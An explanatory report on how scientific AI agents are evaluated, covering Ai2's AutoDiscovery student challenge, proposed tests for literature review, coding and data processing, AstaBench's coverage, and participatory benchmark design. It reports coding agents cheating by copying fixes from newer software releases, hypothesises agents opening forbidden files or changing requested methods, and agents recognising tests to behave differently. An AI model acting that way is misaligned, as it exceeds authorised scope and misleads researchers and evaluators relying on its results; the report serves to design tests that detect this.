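The interviewees proposed training in AI use. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes what this could involve, using a spring 2026 materials science challenge with the University of Washington as an example. Twenty-five teams each proposed a dataset and a research question. Instructors and Ai2 researchers chose ten projects, and students from the other teams joined those projects.

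The students spent several weeks with AutoDiscovery, the agent that Ai2 also tried with cancer researchers. It tests its own hypotheses and ranks them by how far the data departed from the model's predictions, a measure called Bayesian surprise. A highly ranked result could be a discovery, a coincidence or a fault in the data, and the students had to work out which.

One group found a correlation suggesting that the tests used to check lithium-ion batteries may wear the batteries out. This would matter to anyone who measures battery ageing. But the correlation might also exist because batteries that were already failing were tested more often, so confirming the idea would take a controlled experiment.

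Another group studied proteins that switch on under light. AutoDiscovery suggested that inserting a light-sensitive segment worked when a few strong points anchored it, rather than many weak ones. The pattern held for every design the group had tested in the lab and matched a known principle of protein binding. The pattern would be more convincing if it also predicted which new designs would work, because an agent that searches many features of a small set of designs can find a perfect pattern by chance.

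AutoDiscovery failed most clearly on data from 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor configurations. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. With real reactor measurements, it produced about 15 possible leads. The students blamed the simulated data, since the system judges surprise against real-world measurements. That can't be the whole explanation, because a group using six million polymer simulations found a promising exception to an old rule about how atoms' charges are estimated. It would be a good exercise for the next class to work out why the system failed with one set of simulations but not the other.

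The students concluded that AutoDiscovery was most useful for ideas they might not have thought to test, and that it demanded more of the researcher. Luna Yue Huang, who taught the course, said it led them to ask what a researcher's role is "when AI can generate ideas so quickly".

The project is a promising model for training because the students had to challenge the agent's results, but Ai2 doesn't report a test of what they learned. A university could test this by randomly assigning students either to analyse a dataset by hand before using an agent or to use the agent from the start. A month later, both groups would look for planted errors in a new analysis, without AI. If the students who began by hand found more errors, that would be good evidence for the early-career biologist's approach. If they didn't, students could skip the analysis by hand and spend that time learning something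 else.

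## Turning scientists' requirements into tests

Ai2 suggests three tests that would measure how an agent works as well as whether it completes its task. Ai2 describes each test in a sentence and calls them proposals to develop and test with scientists. The first row of the table gives Ai2's ideas, and the other rows show one way to carry them out.

| | Literature review | Coding | Data processing |
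|---|---|---|---|
| **Ai2's proposal** | Does the agent overlook contradictory evidence or draw conclusions that its sources don't support? | Does the code work, and does the agent open files outside its authorised scope? | How do the agent's methods and results compare with an established human workflow? |
| **Illustration: what the agent receives** | A question about a reading programme, and a searchable collection with 12 supporting and eight contradicting studies | A broken script, a folder it may use and a nearby folder it may not | Twenty years of bird counts, and instructions to correct for the weather |
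| **Illustration: what the software records** | Searches, papers opened and the source of each claim | Every file the agent opens, and the finished code | Each version of the script, the tables it produces and the final estimate |
| **Illustration: how scoring works** | One score for contradicting studies found, another for claims that the cited papers support | A pass requires working code and no forbidden files | One score for following the required steps, another for closeness to the human estimate |

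The literature test has to score an agent's conclusion as well as its citations, because an agent could do well on citations by listing everything it finds. It could cite all 20 studies, including those with contradicting evidence, and still conclude that the programme plainly works. Scoring also requires judging whether a paper supports a claim, and people should check at least a sample of those judgements because automated judges agreed only weakly with experts about hypotheses.

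The coding test has to leave the forbidden folder unlocked. In real work a sandbox should block access to it, but in a test, blocking access would make every agent look obedient. The folder also needs to contain something that would help with the task, such as the expected output, because an agent with no reason to look there will pass whether or not it respects limits.

Coding agents take forbidden shortcuts. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* includes Senior SWE-bench, a test of senior-level software engineering. Its developers caught agents consistently cheating, for example by copying fixes from newer releases of the software, and removed five tasks from the score. This makes the score a better measure of coding ability but hides the cheating. A test of whether agents stay within limits should keep such tasks and count the cheating against the agent.

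The data-processing test is hard to score fairly because a human workflow may not be the only good one. Suppose two ecologists analyse the bird counts separately and estimate declines of 3.0% and 2.6% a year. An agent that estimates 2.7% is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so failing it for not matching the first would be unfair. The human workflow may also contain a mistake, in which case an agent will lose marks for avoiding it.

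Edison Scientific, which builds AI tools for research, already runs a similar biology test called BixBench3. Agents receive the raw data from published studies and analyze it themselves. Software then compares 138 of their outputs, such as tables of protein levels, with those from the original studies. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 0.523, at an average cost of about $59. Comparing these outputs shows more about an agent's method than comparing conclusions would, though different methods can still produce similar tables.

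### What AstaBench measures

Ai2 could extend its existing benchmark, AstaBench, which consists of 11 smaller benchmarks. In one, an agent has to find all the papers that match a description, and in another it has to reproduce a study's results from the original code and data. In the hardest ones, it has to carry out a complete research project, from designing the experiments to writing the report.

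According to Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025), each problem has a rubric describing a good answer, and an LLM grades the agent's work against it. The leaderboard reports cost because an agent can often raise its accuracy by attempting a problem many times and taking a vote. Ai2 applies the same prices to every submission, so later price changes don't distort the comparison.

A model with a lower price per token (a short piece of text) can cost more per problem. OpenAI's o3 cost six to ten times as much per token as Google's Gemini Flash. But the agent using Gemini took more steps or got stuck in loops, so it cost four times as much per problem as the one using o3 and scored half as well.

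At the launch in August 2025, no agent scored above 34% on data analysis, while the best tools scored about 85% or higher on answering scientific questions. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a test of biological data analysis, with 81%. The two tests use different problems, but a limit of 34% would poorly describe current agents. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within two points of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost, which supports Ai2's decision to report cost.

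AstaBench covers some fields much better than others. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,918 test problems, of which 1,392 (73%) are purely in computer science. Nearly half of all the problems are Python questions from the website Stack Overflow. Biology has 150 problems, but Ai2 explains that the two biology benchmarks use the same questions, so only 75 are distinct. The data-analysis problems include some social science and history.

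Coverage of the five dimensions of trust is also uneven.

| Dimension | What AstaBench covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Quality of answers, and ability to reproduce published results | Most checks on whether the agent kept to a requested method |
| Objectivity | How fully the agent finds papers and covers a topic | A separate score for contradictory evidence |
| Transparency | Accuracy of citations, and warnings about submissions without logs or code | Whether a scientist could follow the logs |
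| Privacy | Nothing directly | Use of forbidden files and handling of confidential data |
| Accountability | Nothing directly | Whether a person could check the work well enough to answer for it |

Authorised scope would probably be the easiest part of privacy to add to AstaBench, which already runs agents' code in a sandbox and collects logs. Ai2 could place forbidden files in the sandbox and record which ones an agent opens. Accountability is harder to test because it depends on a person as well as the agent. One option is to plant an error in an agent's project, give a scientist an hour with the record and see whether they find the error.

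Such tests will need carefully worded instructions. In October 2025, Ai2 changed the instructions for AstaBench's paper searches to better reflect the scoring. General-purpose agents then scored higher on one of the two search tasks, and costs roughly doubled on both. An agent may likewise break a rule because the instructions were vague. A benchmark could run each task with and without an explicit rule to show whether the agent needs a reminder.

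### Accuracy and acceptable work

Suppose an agent attempts 100 coding tasks and gets 80 right. In ten of those 80, it opens forbidden files, and in five others, it changes the method the researcher requested. Its accuracy is 80%, but only 65 of the 100 tasks (80 − 10 − 5) are done acceptably.

The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. A second agent that got 70 tasks right and broke no rules would score ten points lower on accuracy but five points higher on acceptable work. A psychologist who keeps pupils' records on the same computer as the agent should probably choose the second one.

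Publishing accuracy and the rate of each violation separately would not show how many pieces of work were acceptable. If the five changes of method had occurred in the same tasks as the forbidden files, the rates would still be 10% and 5%, but 70 pieces of work would have been acceptable.

Acceptable work is also a poor measure of harm because it ignores violations in failed tasks, which can expose confidential records even if the code doesn't work. If the agent also opened forbidden files in six of the 20 tasks it got wrong, its rate of acceptable work would still be 65%, although it had broken the limits in 16% of all tasks. A leaderboard should report both figures and the severity of the violations. Even an agent with no violations in 100 tasks could have a true violation rate of almost 3%, at 95% confidence.

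First Proof (2026), a benchmark of mathematical research problems, already tests more than correctness. In October, 30 experts graded anonymised solutions from five AI systems for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. Wrong answers received negative marks, so that submitting nothing would score better than bluffing.

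### Repeated tries

An agent that does a task acceptably once may fail the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this problem with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The Google team tested 18 models and compared how often they were right on a single try with how often they were right on every try at every variant.

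The best five models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When every answer in a family had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the five scored 80.5%. The single-try score alone therefore makes the models look more dependable than they are.

A model that tries each of a family's four variants four times gives 16 answers. If it was right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in about 61% of families. The best models did much better, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain families. Repeating a few tasks many times could miss the ones an agent regularly fails, so a benchmark needs a wide range of tasks as well as repeats.

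The same reasoning applies to the coding agent. Suppose it attempts all 100 tasks four times, and 65% of its attempts are acceptable. If it always succeeds on the same 65 tasks, it will do 65% of the 100 tasks acceptably all four times. If it has the same 65% chance of success on every attempt at every task, that figure falls to 0.65<sup>4</sup>, or about 18%. The true figure would probably be in between, and a single round of testing can't show where.

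*Humanity's First Exam* doesn't provide that figure for research agents, because it tests single answers without tools. Errors in visual perception, which matter less for a literature review, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the gap may be larger than on ordinary questions. Agents that work over many steps have more chances to make errors, though they can also correct them.

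### Who sets the requirements

Ai2's longer-term goal is a participatory benchmark, which would take its rules for sound and safe research partly from scientists. The results will depend heavily on who takes part. Ai2 could start with the network where it found its interviewees, but a benchmark for all of science would need many more people, including some who avoid agents.

The Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, offers a precedent. In November 2025, it worked with Microsoft to ask researchers, data stewards and others what they wanted from agentic AI. Participants rated 11 proposed agents, and the top three were agents to search the literature, prepare data for sharing and find funding. Anyone could take part, and 55% of respondents had never used an agentic AI system, so the survey reached beyond enthusiasts.

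The survey was open to everyone, but its respondents were not representative. It had 1,359 views, and only 83 people completed it. Of these, 44 were in Europe and three in Africa, and only 33 were researchers or scientists. Respondents could suggest improvements and missing features, but they were mostly reacting to 11 proposals that came from Microsoft's earlier discussions with more than 50 UK institutions. A participatory benchmark should recruit people from under-represented fields and countries directly, pay them, and ask what worries them before showing them any draft rules.

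The alliance ranked the agents by their average rating on a scale from 1 ("not useful at all") to 4 ("very useful"). That is a reasonable way to choose a tool to build, but a bad way to set ethical requirements. Suppose 30 scientists rate a rule that agents must keep field notes off company servers. Three anthropologists give it 4, and 27 physicists, who have no field notes, give it 1. The rule would average 1.3 and probably come last, even though only the anthropologists know what a leak could do to the people in the notes.

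It would be better to have a short set of common rules, such as not inventing data and staying within the authorised scope, and let each field add its own. This fits the finding in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* that trust depends on the norms of each discipline. Chemists could then set temperature limits without needing other fields to agree, and an agent would receive a separate score for each field.

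Scientists in the same field will also disagree. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Puzzles to Paradigms* of "evaluative flattening", in which AI systems that help to judge research lose real differences of opinion. A benchmark with one official answer could do the same. If half a panel of political scientists wanted an agent to summarise accounts of torture in full and half wanted it to ask first, the benchmark's developers could publish a score under each rule.

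Simulated researchers would be a cheap supplement to such panels. *PersonaScienceBench* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a range of simulated researchers and found that agents adapted to them differently even when the final task scores were identical. Such tests could show a developer whether an agent treats a cautious user differently from a hurried one. Simulated researchers can't replace the scientists who set the rules, because a simulated anthropologist has no participants to protect and may not raise a concern missing from the model's training data.

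### Benchmarks that scientists already write

Scientists have written tasks for several recent benchmarks. Working researchers contributed 70 tasks from their own workflows to Terminal-Bench-Science, according to Torres (2026, *No. 023*). The tasks cover the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, but not the social sciences.

The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* helps fill that gap with ReplicatorBench, which tests whether agents can replicate studies in the social and behavioural sciences. The center next plans to test whether agents can peer review research and design new studies that follow preregistered plans and ethical guidelines. The study-design test would come closest to what Ai2 has in mind, because it would cover research norms as well as the result.

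Expert judgement takes a lot of time. First Proof's 30 reviewers met for two days to grade five systems' solutions to ten problems, which is up to 60 working days for at most 50 solutions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' attempts and rejected both. The AI as Normal Technology team then spent more than 100 hours on the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. This much expert review isn't practical for every run of a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. Software could check the simple rules, such as which files an agent opened, and scientists could examine a sample of the harder cases.

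### Updates and training to the test

A benchmark can go out of date quickly. When Terminal-Bench-Science came out in August 2026, the best agent passed about 30% of the tasks. *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, scored 52.6%. The developers of Terminal-Bench plan regular releases that add tasks and retire those that are badly specified or that agents have mastered.

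Tests of conduct, such as whether agents leave confidential files alone, should stay in use even if every agent passes, because the next model might not. Tests of ability can be retired at that point, since they no longer help to compare agents. The rules behind the conduct tests will also change when a funder revises its data policy or a field adopts a new standard. A small panel in each field could review the rules every year and publish its reasons, with members serving fixed terms so that the first volunteers don't decide indefinitely.

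Developers will almost certainly train their agents to do well on a benchmark that customers care about. This can make scores on a test of ability meaningless, since an agent may have memorised the answers. Such training is partly desirable when the benchmark tests conduct, because it could teach an agent to stay out of forbidden folders everywhere, as the scientists who wrote the rule wanted. But the agent might instead learn to recognise the test, for example by the name of the forbidden folder, and behave differently in a real laboratory.

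Benchmark designers usually keep some tasks private so that agents can't simply learn the test. Snorkel AI uses hidden tasks for the official scores in its knowledge-work benchmark and moves some into the public set about every six months. Kelly and colleagues have released only about a fifth of their questions. A participatory benchmark could publish all its rules, so that scientists can debate them, and keep most of the tasks secret. The hidden tasks should use different software, file names and fields of research from the public ones. If an agent respected limits in 98% of public tasks but only 80% of hidden ones, it would have learned to handle the public tasks better than it had learned the rule they test.

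Ai2 is an awkward choice to keep the hidden tasks because it wants to use the benchmark on its own agents as well as other developers'. Its staff could unintentionally influence the scores by knowing what the tasks look like. A university or scientific society could hold the tasks and run the official tests, while Ai2 supplied the software.
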